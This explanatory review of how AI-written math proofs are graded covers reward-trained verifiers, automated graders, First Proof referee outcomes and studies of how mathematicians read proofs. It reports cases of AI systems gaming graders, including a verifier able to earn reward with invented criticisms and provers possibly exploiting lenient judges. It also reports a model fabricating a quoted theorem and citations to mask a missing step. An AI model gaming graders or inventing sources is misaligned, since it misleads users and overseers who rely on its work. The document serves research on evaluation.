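Dekoninck and colleagues also used their human verdicts as rewards to train a small open model as a judge, which raised its accuracy from 70.7% to 83.8%. GPT-5 reached 90.8% by taking a majority vote of five attempts. The team describes this as on a par with people, since two human judges agree 90.4% of the time. If about 5% of the human verdicts are wrong, even a perfect judge would score only about 95% on this test. Training on those verdicts also rewards a model for repeating the human mistakes.

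Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model called the verifier to grade proofs, then used it to train a prover. Experts first scored proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier learned to list a proof's problems and predict the expert's score, and its reward was 1 minus the difference between the two scores. It could therefore earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the reasons. To prevent this, the team had experts rate the verifier's criticisms and trained another model to check whether each reported problem was real and justified the score. With this check added to the reward, the average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before.

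The prover then had to write a proof and assess it. The verifier's score for the proof made up 76% of the reward, and the accuracy of the self-assessment made up the other 24%. A prover whose proof scored 0 could still receive a reward of 0.24 if it correctly explained what was wrong, but it received nothing if it called the proof correct.

In the last two rounds of training, people no longer labelled any proofs. The system examined each proof many times and counted it as correct if no criticism survived checking. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgments, and that experts who marked the finished model's work gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. The method still depends on the verifier finding each error in at least one attempt. If the verifier always misses a certain kind of error, the system labels proofs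 with that error as correct and trains the prover to write more of them.

*ProofVerifier* (2026) also reduced the human labelling work, by a factor of more than 12. It relied on agreement between several language models and had people audit the results. But Schmitt and colleagues noticed that different models sometimes take the same unjustified shortcut, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

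### What happened when provers trained on imperfect graders

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a small prover on an automated grader's marks. They first tested possible graders on 438 solutions to 22 problems that people had already marked. For each problem, they subtracted the average from each set of marks, as GRPO does in training. If people give three attempts 7, 3 and 2 points and a grader gives them 5, 1 and 0, the differences from the average are the same, so the grader's harshness doesn't harm training. After this adjustment, the chosen grader's marks differed from the human marks by an average of 1.21 points with a strict prompt and 1.56 with a simple one.

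During this stage of training, the prover's score rose from 33.3% to 44.9% on ProofBench, but only from 39.5% to 40.0% on IMO-ProofBench. Another automated grader, Gemini 3 Pro, gave these scores, so they could have included credit for proofs that satisfied a grader without being correct. To check, an experienced member of the team read a sample. The reader agreed with Gemini on most problems, found it slightly generous at times, and saw no clear sign that the prover had learned to exploit it. The one large disagreement was over a long calculation for an IMO problem, which Gemini had scored much too high. This is reassuring, although it is based on one person's reading of a sample.

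*Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) cites a study by Dang and colleagues in which a system kept revising a proof until it settled on a wrong one that both the solver and the system's own grader rated as essentially correct.

*Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) measured this kind of failure directly, because the prover wrote its proofs in Lean. To save time, a trained evaluator predicted Lean's verdict on some attempts, and Lean itself checked about 43% of them. With a good evaluator, the prover finished slightly ahead of two trained on Lean's verdicts alone. Weaker evaluators became much less reliable as the training went on. By step 250, one was accepting 74.1% of the proofs that Lean would have rejected, and another 99.6%. A developer who trains on prose proofs has no program like Lean to reveal the problem, and would need experts to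 keep marking new samples of the prover's work.

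## Judging a correct proof that takes an unexpected route

A false rejection is easier to miss than a false acceptance, because people read accepted proofs and may find the error, but few go back to a proof that an expert has failed. One worry with AI-generated proofs is that graders fail correct ones because they didn't expect the method. Developers have caught automated graders doing this, or something close to it. Human experts passed the proofs in the best-documented examples, but there are too few examples to show how often experts make this mistake.

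### A marking scheme that fits only one proof

Every nonempty finite set has as many subsets of even size as of odd size. For example, the set {1, 2, 3} has four subsets of even size (the empty set, {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}) and four of odd size.

One proof uses algebra. Write C(n, k) for the number of subsets of size k. By the binomial theorem,

(1 + x)ⁿ = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1)x + C(n, 2)x² + … + C(n, n)xⁿ

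If x = −1, the left side is 0 and the right side is the number of even-sized subsets minus the number of odd-sized ones, so there are equally many of each.

Another proof uses no algebra. It fixes one element and pairs each subset that lacks it with the same subset plus that element. Every subset belongs to exactly one pair. The two subsets in a pair differ in size by 1, so one has an even number of elements and the other has an odd number.

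Suppose an examiner has only the first proof in mind and writes this marking scheme:

- 1 point for expressing the two counts in terms of C(n, k)
- 2 points for stating the binomial theorem
- 3 points for setting x = −1 and simplifying
- 1 point for the conclusion

A grader who applied the scheme literally would give the pairing proof 1 point out of 7. A sensible grader would give it 7, but only after putting the scheme aside and checking the pairing from scratch. That check takes a minute here but could take days for a ten-page proof, and a grader without that much time has to guess.

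Incomplete proofs are harder to treat fairly. A student who states the binomial theorem but gets the substitution wrong keeps 3 points. A student who describes the pairing but forgets to explain why every subset is in exactly one pair is arguably closer to a full proof, but the scheme lists no points for the pairing idea.

Examiners can sometimes avoid the problem by awarding points for results instead of steps. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, experts reviewed marking schemes written by language models and noticed that partial credit usually followed the official solution. For one American olympiad problem, Evan Chen's official scheme instead gave credit based on the strength of the bound the student proved, whatever the method. This approach works only if the problem has useful partial results that don't depend on the method.

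Luong and colleagues think olympiad solutions rarely fall completely outside the marking scheme, which usually covers the one or two most common approaches. Research problems have no such scheme and often have only one known solution.

### New arguments in First Proof

First Proof's referees had evidently seen the contributors' solutions, so they knew one way to solve each problem. Abouzaid and colleagues single out Problems 3, 5 and 9 as ones where AI systems found different arguments. Five of the 17 passes in June were on these three problems.

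Problem 5 is to determine whether a random version of the heat equation can have more than one invariant measure. The equation describes a string with both ends held at height 0. The string smooths out over time while random noise shakes every part of it, and it gets an upward push wherever its height is exactly 0. An invariant measure is a probability distribution over the string's possible shapes that stays the same as time passes.

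Mathematicians usually show that there is at most one by proving that the noise eventually makes the starting shape irrelevant. This is difficult here because the push is infinitely concentrated at height 0. The contributors wrote in advance that the push was too irregular for the classical methods, including a coupling argument based on Girsanov's theorem, which compares the probabilities of a random process with and without an added push. They used newer methods, which only require the influence of the starting shape to fade in the long run. Their proof took four to five weeks.

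ProofCouncil's solution went back to Girsanov's theorem, which first required showing that the total effect of the push was small enough. The solution proves this in Lemma 1 by dividing time into short intervals, estimating the effect of the push in each, and combining the estimates using Khoa Lê's stochastic sewing lemma. The sewing lemma gives conditions under which such local estimates add up to a reliable estimate for the whole period.

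With this bound, ProofCouncil could treat the push as a small disturbance of the equation without it. That simpler equation has a known invariant measure. ProofCouncil then used Girsanov's theorem to show that any collection of shapes with probability zero under that measure also has probability zero for the original string after a finite time, whatever its starting shape. A classical argument completed the proof of uniqueness. The contributors had also used a sewing lemma, but differently, and their intermediate result was somewhat weaker because it concerned only long-run behaviour.

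All three referees rated ProofCouncil's proof essentially flawless, though they wanted the importance of Lemma 1 explained before its proof, some of the notation defined, and Lê's paper cited where it is used. The proof was a good test of whether referees would accept an unexpected method, because anyone who shared the contributors' view of the problem had reason to expect a Girsanov argument to fail.

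Problem 3 concerns a list of items whose weights add up to 1. Each item is chosen independently with probability p, so the total weight of the chosen items is p on average. The task is to find the values of p for which, for every possible list of weights, this total is at least p with probability at least p.

Small examples rule out many values of p. With two items of weight 1/2 and p between 1/2 and 1, the total reaches p only if both items are chosen, which has probability p², less than p. With three items of weight 1/3 and p = 0.4, at least two items must be chosen, which has probability 0.352. The same example works for every p between 1/3 and 1/2. The hard part is the range up to 1/3, where the contributors had only a partial answer.

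The contributors regarded their main idea as the observation that the question is connected to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, an almost 40-year-old problem about sums of real numbers. They used a known partial result on that conjecture to prove the inequality for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

ProofCouncil missed the connection but proved the inequality for p = 1/k, where k is any positive whole number, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The second family, which includes values such as 2/7, seems to be new. A marking scheme based on the contributors' solution would probably have given most of its points for the missed connection. The three referees criticized the omission and some missing citations but judged the mathematics correct and novel, and all recommended minor revisions.

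It is less clear that ProofCouncil had fully answered the question. The contributors' solution covered a continuous but tiny range of p, while ProofCouncil's covered infinitely many separate values, some much larger. Neither answer includes the other, so a grader could not judge whether ProofCouncil's was complete simply by comparing it with the contributors' solution.

The referees did not pass every partial answer, however. They rejected the solution from Momus, which proved only the case p = 1/k, used a known argument without citing it, and wrongly conjectured that no other positive values work.

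Problem 9 is to find a combinatorial interpretation of certain numbers, meaning objects that the numbers count. There can be several right answers. For example, 6 is the number of two-element subsets of a four-element set and also the number of shortest routes between opposite corners of a 2 × 2 grid of streets.

Three AI systems found correct interpretations of the numbers in Problem 9, each different from the others and from the contributors'. ProofCouncil's used ordered set partitions, which are ways of dividing a set into groups and putting the groups in order. The referees found it simpler than the human interpretation but more contrived. They found the other two slightly unnatural, Moonshot's because it combined a permutation with an unrelated partition, and ChatGPT's because it attached an extra number to each object.

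All three solutions passed with minor revisions. The referees also complained about citations and exposition, so we can't tell whether a more natural interpretation would have earned a flawless verdict. The organizers had asked the referees to assess novelty as well as correctness, so a new idea could count in a solution's favour. Olympiad markers normally give no points for novelty.

### Telling automated graders to credit other methods

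Luong and colleagues report that their automated grader for IMO-ProofBench is sometimes too harsh on unconventional but correct solutions. Their printed example is less clear-cut because the solution contained an error. A model solved a geometry problem by a method entirely different from the reference solution, but its key lemma was false as written because it left out a necessary condition, that a certain line segment must keep the same direction. With the condition added, the lemma was easy to prove, and the rest of the solution was complete. A human expert gave the solution 6 points out of 7, and the automated grader gave it 0.

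The grader's instructions, which allowed only scores of 7, 6, 1 or 0, may explain why the score fell so far. A 6 required a sound central argument, and a 1 required progress specifically mentioned in the problem's guidelines. Once the grader had judged that the false lemma ruined the argument, a solution by an unforeseen method had little chance of earning even 1 point. Luong and colleagues do not say how often this happens, and they note that the grader generally tends to score too high.

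Other developers ask their graders to credit alternative methods. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* instructs its automated grader, ProofGrader, to treat the marking scheme as advice. If a proof uses another valid method, the grader should match its steps to the checkpoints with the same logical role. It should not deduct points for a missing step that the new method doesn't need. Qu and colleagues use an almost identical policy. Under these instructions, the pairing proof about subsets should get full marks, because the pairing replaces both the binomial theorem and the substitution.

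*RefGrader* (2025), another grader for competition proofs, has stricter rules. An alternative main step must pass a test of structural equivalence and must not contradict key facts in the reference solution. An incomplete alternative earns nothing, even when its central insight is correct, so the student who left the pairing argument slightly unfinished would get no credit for it.

The ProofGrader team tested whether flexible instructions help models grade proofs. The team gave three models a reference solution and a marking scheme, and told them either to allow valid alternatives or to penalize any departure from the scheme. The table compares the models' marks with the experts'. A positive bias means that the model marked more generously than the experts, and a higher ranking agreement means that its ordering of the proofs for each problem was closer to theirs.

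| Grader | Instructions | Average error (points) | Bias (points) | Ranking agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | flexible | 0.96 | −0.01 | 0.50 |
| o3 | strict | 1.10 | −0.30 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | flexible | 1.34 | +0.63 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | strict | 1.23 | +0.32 | 0.48 |
| o4-mini | flexible | 1.37 | +0.76 | 0.48 |
| o4-mini | strict | 1.27 | +0.40 | 0.44 |

Strict grading instructions lowered each model's marks by 0.3 to 0.4 points on average. This made Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini more accurate, since both had been too generous, but it made o3 less accurate. All three models also became worse at ranking the proofs. The strict graders may have marked down valid proofs that took unusual routes, but the team did not report results for such proofs separately.

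Unusual methods are probably not the main reason for marks that are too low. The team examined 50 solutions that ProofGrader had scored very differently from the experts. Where it had been too harsh, it had commonly penalized false starts that the proof later abandoned, penalized one flaw twice, or demanded trivial justifications. The marking scheme also sometimes misled it into giving high marks to a proof that closely followed the scheme's structure but depended on a false claim.

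### How often AI proofs of Euclid took a different route

*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) measured how often AI systems depart from a known proof. The researchers asked three models to prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. For each proposition, the models received the statement and a list of the definitions, axioms and earlier propositions they could cite. They did not receive Euclid's proof, though they had very probably seen the *Elements* in training.

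An AI judge then compared each new proof with the one in Thomas Heath's English translation and assigned it one of four categories: the same citations, the same route in more or less detail, a valid but different route, or an error. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the whole book three times and took a different route in about 27% of its proofs. The other two models went through it once each, and Claude Fable 5.1 took a different route in 34 of 465 proofs (7%) and GPT-6 Astra in 161 (35%). For Opus, the share rose from 10% among propositions with the shortest human proofs to 69% among those with the longest.

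The models tended to argue from first principles. About 40% of the citations in Opus's proofs were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% in Heath's. A marking scheme that gave points for citing particular earlier theorems would often fail to give such proofs credit.

Proposition 18 of Book V is an extreme case, where the AI proof and Heath's share no citations. The proposition states that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. Heath's proof is by contradiction and cites three earlier propositions. The AI proof instead uses Euclid's definition, under which a is to b as c is to d if, for all positive whole numbers m and n, ma compares with nb (greater, equal or less) in the same way as mc compares with nd.

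In modern notation, a direct proof has to compare m(a + b) with nb. If n is no larger than m, then m(a + b) is always greater than nb, and m(c + d) is greater than nd for the same reason. If n is larger than m, subtracting mb from both sides leaves a comparison of ma with (n − m)b. By assumption, this has the same result as comparing mc with (n − m)d, so the new ratios are equal too. The direct proof does not need Euclid's additional assumption that a magnitude in a required proportion exists. A grader who treated Euclid's proof as the standard could therefore mark down a proof that assumes less.

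The AI judge flagged errors in 29 of Opus's 1,395 proofs. Two mathematically trained members of the team reviewed all 29, confirmed 26 and overturned three. All three concerned Propositions 9 and 10 of Book IX, which are about sequences such as 1, 4, 16, 64, where each term is the previous one multiplied by the same number. The statements given to the models mentioned only square numbers, but Heath's reference proofs also dealt with cubes. The judge had treated the absence of cubes as a missing case because it was checking the AI proofs against what Heath's proofs covered instead of what the statements asked for.

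After these corrections, 371 of Opus's proofs were classed as taking a different route, and the judge had wrongly flagged one of them (0.3%). It had wrongly flagged two of the 934 that followed Heath's route in more or less detail (0.2%). The judge therefore showed no clear bias against different routes.

This result may not carry over to other graders. Li and colleagues told the judge to presume a proof was valid and to call it an error only for a short list of specific defects, which makes false rejections less likely but could let more bad proofs through. The experts checked only 18 of the accepted proofs that took a different route. They confirmed all 18 but found four borderline.

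Only the proofs that took a different route from Heath's got an extra check for impossible geometric configurations, which found 11 real errors. If graders examine unusual proofs more closely than familiar ones, they will find a larger share of the errors in the unusual proofs, which may then seem less reliable than they are.

### Why false rejections are hard to count

The five passes on Problems 3, 5 and 9 are weak evidence about how often experts reject unusual proofs. Even if experts failed 45% of correct but unusual proofs, all five would still pass about one time in 20. Selection also biases the sample. We count these five proofs as correct because the referees passed them, so a correct proof that they had failed would not be on the list.

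The reasons First Proof's referees gave for their rejections are more reassuring because other people can check many of them. The referees constructed an explicit counterexample to a lemma in Moonshot's solution to Problem 3. One referee showed that two inequalities in Momus's solution to Problem 4 are false, because enlarging the shapes by a factor of c multiplies one side by c⁴ and the other by c⁵. Rejections like these are unlikely to be reactions to an unfamiliar style.

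Rejecting a proof because the referee could not follow it would be more worrying. The organizers' rule that a correct proof should get a verdict of minor revisions or better covered only comprehensible proofs, so it did not protect a correct proof that was too strange for its referees to understand.

Experts sometimes reject correct solutions, as some of IMProofBench's second reviewers did when they did not know a cited result. These errors were discovered only because two mathematicians had graded the same answers. An unusual proof is more likely to expose such gaps in a grader's knowledge.

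When rejected proofs are not regraded, most corrections in the public record concern proofs first thought correct and later found wrong. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after First Proof's first round, OpenAI said that at least five of its ten attempts were probably correct, but that experts had found an error in one it had previously been confident about. Mathematicians have much more reason to keep checking a proof that a company says is correct than to reread one that experts have rejected.

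An experiment could measure the bias directly. Researchers would collect theorems that have both a standard proof and an unusual one, and establish that both proofs are correct before any grader sees them. A Lean proof would help confirm that a proof is correct only if it followed the same argument. One writer would put all the proofs into the same style so that differences in prose didn't affect the grades.

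Each grader would see only one randomly chosen proof of each theorem, and half the graders would also get the standard proof as a reference solution. Some proofs would contain planted errors, since otherwise a grader could get a perfect score by passing everything. The researchers could compare how often graders wrongly rejected standard and unusual proofs, and see whether having a reference solution made the difference larger.

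Suppose graders wrongly reject 5% of standard proofs and 10% of unusual ones. The researchers would need about 430 verdicts on each kind of correct proof to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 45 minutes each, as in *QEDBENCH*, these verdicts would take about 650 hours, plus the time for grading proofs with planted errors. If the proofs were research-level and took half a day each, the correct ones alone would take about 430 working days.

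A much easier first step would be to give new referees the 14 solutions that were presented as complete but that First Proof rejected in June, without telling the referees the original verdicts.

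## Fluent but flawed proofs and how readers miss the error

Experts may sometimes reject a correct proof because it looks strange, but there is better evidence that they accept proofs that read well and seem complete but contain a false step. Education researchers studied how mathematicians check proofs long before language models could write them, and their results help explain which errors readers miss.

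### How mathematicians read a proof

In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) watched eight research mathematicians judge up to eight short arguments in number theory while thinking aloud. He presented four arguments as students' work and the other four as possible submissions to an expository journal. The mathematicians read a total of 225 assertions they could reasonably have questioned. They accepted 122 at once, rejected 20 and could not decide about six. They hesitated over the other 77 and then found a reason to accept them.

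Many of these reasons were not proofs. The mathematicians worked out a full argument for the step 15 times and an informal one 33 times. They relied on examples 19 times, and the other 10 cases fitted no pattern. One mathematician had to decide whether 3^a + 1 leaves remainder 2 on division by 8 for every even number a. He tried a = 2, got 10 and moved on. The assertion is true, because 3^a is a power of 9 when a is even, and every power of 9 leaves remainder 1 on division by 8. But with the same check he would also have accepted a false assertion that failed only from a = 4 onwards.

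The mathematicians disagreed most about a five-line proof that if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n. The student wrote n × n = 3x and concluded that 3 divides n. All eight noticed that this follows from the theorem that a prime dividing a product must divide one of the factors. Five eventually called the proof invalid, with reservations, because they did not know whether the student was allowed to assume that theorem.

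In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock recorded readers' eye movements instead of asking them to think aloud, which can change how people read. Twelve mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates judged six short proofs. The mathematicians reliably rejected the three with clear mistakes, while the undergraduates did not. The mathematicians disagreed about the other three, and split six to six on one argument about the number e. A mathematician who rejected that argument could not tell which definition of the exponential function it relied on.

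Such splits seem to depend on the kind of argument. In *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments and found that opinion was divided on a computer-assisted proof and a purely visual one. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) report that 62% accepted the computer-assisted proof and 39% the visual one, while agreement exceeded 98% on the other three. The mathematicians accepted two of those, both textbook proofs, and rejected the third, which argued from examples alone.

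The eye movements also showed that the undergraduates spent 55% of their reading time on formulas and the mathematicians 45%. Both groups spent about the same amount of time on the formulas, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words, which contain most of the logic. Alcock adds in a 2016 blog post for Oxford University Press that the mathematicians' eyes moved back and forth more than the students' did, particularly where the proof left a justification implicit.

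Several of Weber's mathematicians said they read a proof once for the big picture before checking the details. The eye-tracking data do not support this. On average, mathematicians had spent half their reading time before they first looked at the last line. The test proofs were short, so the habit might appear only with longer texts, but Inglis and Alcock (2018) later tracked experts reading whole research papers in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics* and again found no skimming. If referees read this way, they reach a proof's hardest step only after pages of other material have given them an impression of the author.

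### Why the usual cues fail

Readers cannot check everything. In a study of refereeing based on 95 interviews with journal editors, Greiffenhagen notes that checking a proof is surprisingly difficult and that mathematicians know the published literature contains many mistakes. Readers therefore decide where to slow down by looking at who wrote the proof, how well the author handles notation, where the detail is and which papers the author cites. These signs were never perfect, and language models make all of them less reliable.

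*The role of authorial context in mathematicians evaluations of proof* describes mathematicians who judge an argument more critically when it comes from an undergraduate than when the same argument comes from a colleague. This can be sensible, since a colleague who skips a step can probably fill it in. A language model's record is a much poorer guide to its next proof than a colleague's. In First Proof's June test, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received the same prompt for every problem, yet two of its solutions were essentially flawless and another relied on a theorem that did not exist.

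Good writing is weaker evidence of correctness in a machine's proof than in a person's, because a person usually has to understand a subject before writing about it in the accepted style. Suppose half of a set of human proofs are correct, and 90% of the correct ones read well but only 20% of the wrong ones do. A proof that reads well then has an 82% chance of being correct. If 90% of the wrong proofs also read well, the chance is only 50%. Machine proofs are closer to this second case. The referees found ChatGPT's solution to Problem 8 generally lucid, but its crucial step was missing. One referee called ChatGPT's solution to Problem 6 "not well written", though it was correct.

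The format of a proof could mislead readers before language models existed. Weber describes a 1989 study by Martin and Harel in which trainee teachers accepted flawed arguments in the traditional two-column format and rejected valid ones written as paragraphs.

First Proof's referees could not assume that a solution with careful small steps was also sound in its large ones. Abouzaid and colleagues report that AI solutions sometimes passed over the hardest step with an appeal to "standard arguments". ChatGPT's solution to Problem 8 covered easy material at length and then gave one vague paragraph where the proof needed a substantial argument. When a specialist calls an argument "standard" in a paper, it usually means that other specialists know it, but a model can reproduce the phrase without having any argument to support it.

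A language model can produce a plausible author, title and proposition number without opening the paper, but such a specific reference suggests to readers that the writer found the proposition there. Citations had improved by October, but the First Proof referees still judged them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

### Three errors behind a citation

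The June test contains three good examples, all from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. In each, most of the reasoning is correct, and the error is in what the solution takes from other people's work.

Problem 4 concerns maps from one four-dimensional box onto another that never enlarge the area of a surface. If the first box is much thinner than the second in its shortest direction, it must be large enough in other directions to compensate. The task is to prove a precise version of this. ChatGPT stated a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially the problem itself and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of a paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. The paper exists and covers a closely related subject, but it does not contain the theorem. ChatGPT then trivially deduced the required result from the quoted theorem. A referee who checked only the deduction would have found nothing wrong, but all three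 referees noticed that ChatGPT had invented the quoted theorem.

The error in Problem 5 is subtler. The question was whether a randomly shaken string can have more than one invariant measure, meaning a probability distribution over its shapes that doesn't change over time. ChatGPT correctly showed that at least one exists. To prove that there is no other, it needed a property of the string's later behaviour to hold from every starting shape, but the result it cited guarantees the property only from almost every starting shape, which allows exceptions with total probability zero.

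A simpler process shows why the exceptions matter. A counter sits on a number between 0 and 1. If the number is not 0, the counter jumps to a new number chosen uniformly at random from the interval. If the number is 0, the counter stays there forever.

The uniform distribution on the interval is an invariant measure, because an evenly spread counter stays evenly spread after one more jump. The chance of landing exactly on 0 is zero, so the next position is evenly spread from almost every starting point. But a counter that starts at 0 never moves, so this single exception creates a second invariant measure, "always at 0". There could be no second measure if the next position were evenly spread from every starting point, including 0.

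ChatGPT's own solution used the label "key point" for the property at every point. The wrong citation removed the problem's main difficulty in one sentence, and Abouzaid and colleagues thought a non-expert would have trouble isolating the mistake. All three referees recommended rejection.

In Problem 3, which asks when a weighted random total is likely to reach its average, ChatGPT reduced the hard range of probabilities, up to 1/3, to two lemmas. One compares arbitrary weights with equal ones, and the other estimates how often a total with equal weights reaches its average. The reduction was straightforward and seemed correct. ChatGPT cited papers for both lemmas, but the papers contained neither, and the solution did not explain how to derive either one.

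The lemma about weights was also suspiciously strong. Even a slightly weaker version would imply a form of Csóka's conjecture, which is open. The problem's contributors suspected that settling the whole range up to 1/3 might be about as hard as fully proving the long-standing Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. A referee who knew this had good reason to doubt a short solution even before finding the faulty step.

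### The first round of First Proof

The referees caught these errors because the organizers had arranged for two or three specialists to read each solution. First Proof's first round had no such arrangement. On 5 February 2026, 11 mathematicians published ten questions that had come up in their research. They already knew the answers but kept them encrypted for a short time (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, *First Proof*, 2026). Anyone could submit a solution. Nobody enforced rules about human help, and judging the submissions was left to public discussion.

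The organizers themselves had also tried the questions on AI models. The models produced confident proofs for all ten questions, but only those for Problems 9 and 10 were correct (Howlett, 2026, *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*). A proof nearly identical to the one needed for Problem 9 turned out to exist already. An archived copy of organizer Martin Hairer's website contained a sketch of the proof for Problem 1, but the models still could not fill in the gaps.

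OpenAI posted its attempts at all ten problems on 14 February. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said he and his colleagues believed six had a high chance of being correct. Howlett reported the same day that mathematicians had pointed to possible gaps in at least one of the six. Several other submissions that had looked credible came under suspicion almost as soon as the organizers released their own solutions.

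By 20 February, OpenAI had reduced its list to Problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. It had at first thought its proof for Problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and further analysis by the community. The company did not say what the error was. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the correction within a week, but people outside the company had done much of the checking.

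The way OpenAI prepared its proofs may have made errors harder to see. For some problems, its staff chose the best of a few attempts, and they sometimes asked the model to expand or clarify parts of a proof after experts had commented. Both steps can improve the mathematics, but they can also remove the clumsy wrong proofs and leave a persuasive wrong one. OpenAI also had its model exchange messages with ChatGPT to verify proofs and improve their style, but OpenAI still misjudged Problem 2.

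Other participants were more cautious. In *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches*, Armstrong, Kempe and Munos reported AI solutions to Problems 3 and 10 but said both were still being audited.

### When graders accept a bad proof

A year earlier, wrong proofs had been much easier to find because there were so many. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, had people mark language models' solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Nearly all the models scored below 5%, and their answers routinely included false claims of success. These results are now out of date, since AI systems solved five of the six IMO problems that July and all six in 2026. Some systems also now report failure more often. Anthropic's Siege, for example, declined half of First Proof's October problems.

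A strong system can still produce a wrong proof that satisfies automated graders. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a Nemotron-based system that officially entered the 2026 IMO. It wrote proofs and submitted only those that passed a panel of automated graders. Within 100 minutes the panel had accepted a proof for each of the six problems. The IMO's markers gave four of the proofs full marks, but gave the proofs for Problems 3 and 6 only one point each. The total of 30 was just enough for a gold medal. A separate jury of models had also given credit to the two flawed proofs.

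The search contributes to this problem. Suppose a panel wrongly accepts only 2% of bad proofs, and a system writes 100 bad proofs of a problem it cannot solve. If the panel's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one proof gets through is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A human marker then receives a proof whose error the panel missed.

Automated graders also tend to mark too high. In the test by Gonzalez and colleagues, four of them gave higher average marks than the human experts. Llama 4 Maverick had the largest gap, inflating the average by up to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Good form may partly explain this, as it did when ProofGrader gave high marks to false proofs that followed the marking scheme's structure.

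### A false proof to practise on

The following argument imitates the pattern that First Proof's referees described.

*Claim.* If n is an odd number greater than 1, and n divides 2ⁿ − 2, then n is prime.

*Proof.* Let p be a prime factor of n, and write n = pm.

1. By Fermat's little theorem, 2^p and 2 leave the same remainder on division by p.
2. Raising both to the power m shows that 2^(pm), which is 2ⁿ, leaves the same remainder as 2^m.
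3. Since p divides n and n divides 2ⁿ − 2, the numbers 2ⁿ and 2 also leave the same remainder on division by p.
4. Therefore p divides 2^m − 2, which equals 2 × (2^(m−1) − 1). As p is odd, it divides 2^(m−1) − 1.
5. By a standard argument about the orders of elements, this is possible only if m = 1.
6. Hence n = p, and n is prime.

Steps 1 to 4 are correct, and the proof applies Fermat's little theorem properly. Orders are also the right idea to use in step 5. The order of 2 with respect to p is the smallest positive exponent k for which 2^k leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. But the theory of orders shows that p divides 2^(m−1) − 1 whenever m − 1 is a multiple of the order, which is true for infinitely many m.

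Step 5 fails when p = 3 and m = 3, because 3 divides 2² − 1 but m is not 1.

The claim itself is much harder to refute by trial, because it holds for every odd number below 341. It fails at 341, which is 11 × 31. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024 = 3 × 341 + 1, 2¹⁰ leaves remainder 1 on division by 341, and so does its 34th power, 2³⁴⁰. Doubling shows that 2³⁴¹ leaves remainder 2, so 341 divides 2³⁴¹ − 2 without being prime. Someone who tested the claim on the first hundred odd numbers would become more confident in a false theorem, whereas testing step 5 takes a few seconds.

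### Reading methods that help

Most evidence for particular reading methods comes from individual proofs, so it shows that a method can catch an error but not how often it does.

Before reading a solution, a referee can ask what makes the problem difficult and then look for where the proof deals with it. First Proof's contributors did something similar when they wrote down where the difficulty lay. For Problem 8, it was the final verification, so a referee who began there would have reached the weak part of ChatGPT's solution without first reading all the easy material. In Problem 5, the solution's own label pointed to the step that failed. But this method depends on knowing the subject, and an unfamiliar proof may have its difficulty somewhere the referee doesn't expect.

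Explaining a step in one's own words may also help. Inglis and Alcock cite a 1989 study in which the people who best understood explanations in science textbooks had more often explained the material to themselves. This is a correlation, and the texts were not proofs. Still, a reader who tries to explain a step justified "by a standard argument" soon finds out whether they know such an argument.

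Readers can check a proof by testing it on small cases, one step at a time. A mathematician in Weber's study wanted to check a formula that sums the divisors of n by adding d and n/d for each divisor d smaller than the square root of n. He tried 8 and got (1 + 8) + (2 + 4) = 15, which is right. He then saw that the formula works because each divisor below the square root has a partner above it. In seven of the 19 cases where Weber's mathematicians relied on examples, the example led to a general reason in this way.

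It also helps to try a case that the proof excludes. The same proof had established that n is not a perfect square. With n = 9, the formula gives 1 + 9 = 10, but the divisors add up to 13 because 3 is its own partner, so the proof needs that condition. If a condition seems to make no difference, either it is unnecessary or the proof is missing something.

Testing a claim on small examples is better at exposing errors than at ruling them out. In six of Weber's cases, a mathematician accepted an assertion after failing to find a counterexample. First Proof's referees used similar tests to reject solutions. In Problem 4, for example, a change of scale showed that Momus's inequalities were false.

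The June results most strongly support the advice to look up a proof's citations. The referees found a wrong or unsupported citation in all five of ChatGPT's failed solutions, but in only two of the five that passed. In each failed solution, an essential part of the proof depended on the citation. The faults in the two that passed were easy to repair. One credited an embedding to the wrong source, and the other did not give the right location for a real theorem.

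Checking a citation is often quick. For example, it takes minutes to see whether Proposition 9.1 contains the theorem attributed to it. In its solution to Problem 10, Momus invented a definition and cited a paper older than the general version of the concept, so the date alone was a warning. The error in Problem 5 took more care to find, because the cited result was real and differed from what the proof needed by the word "almost". A referee has to compare the exact conditions in such cases, which can take much longer if the paper uses different notation. Citation checking is also hard to automate. The harnesses in the June test tried to check their citations, but many bad ones remained.

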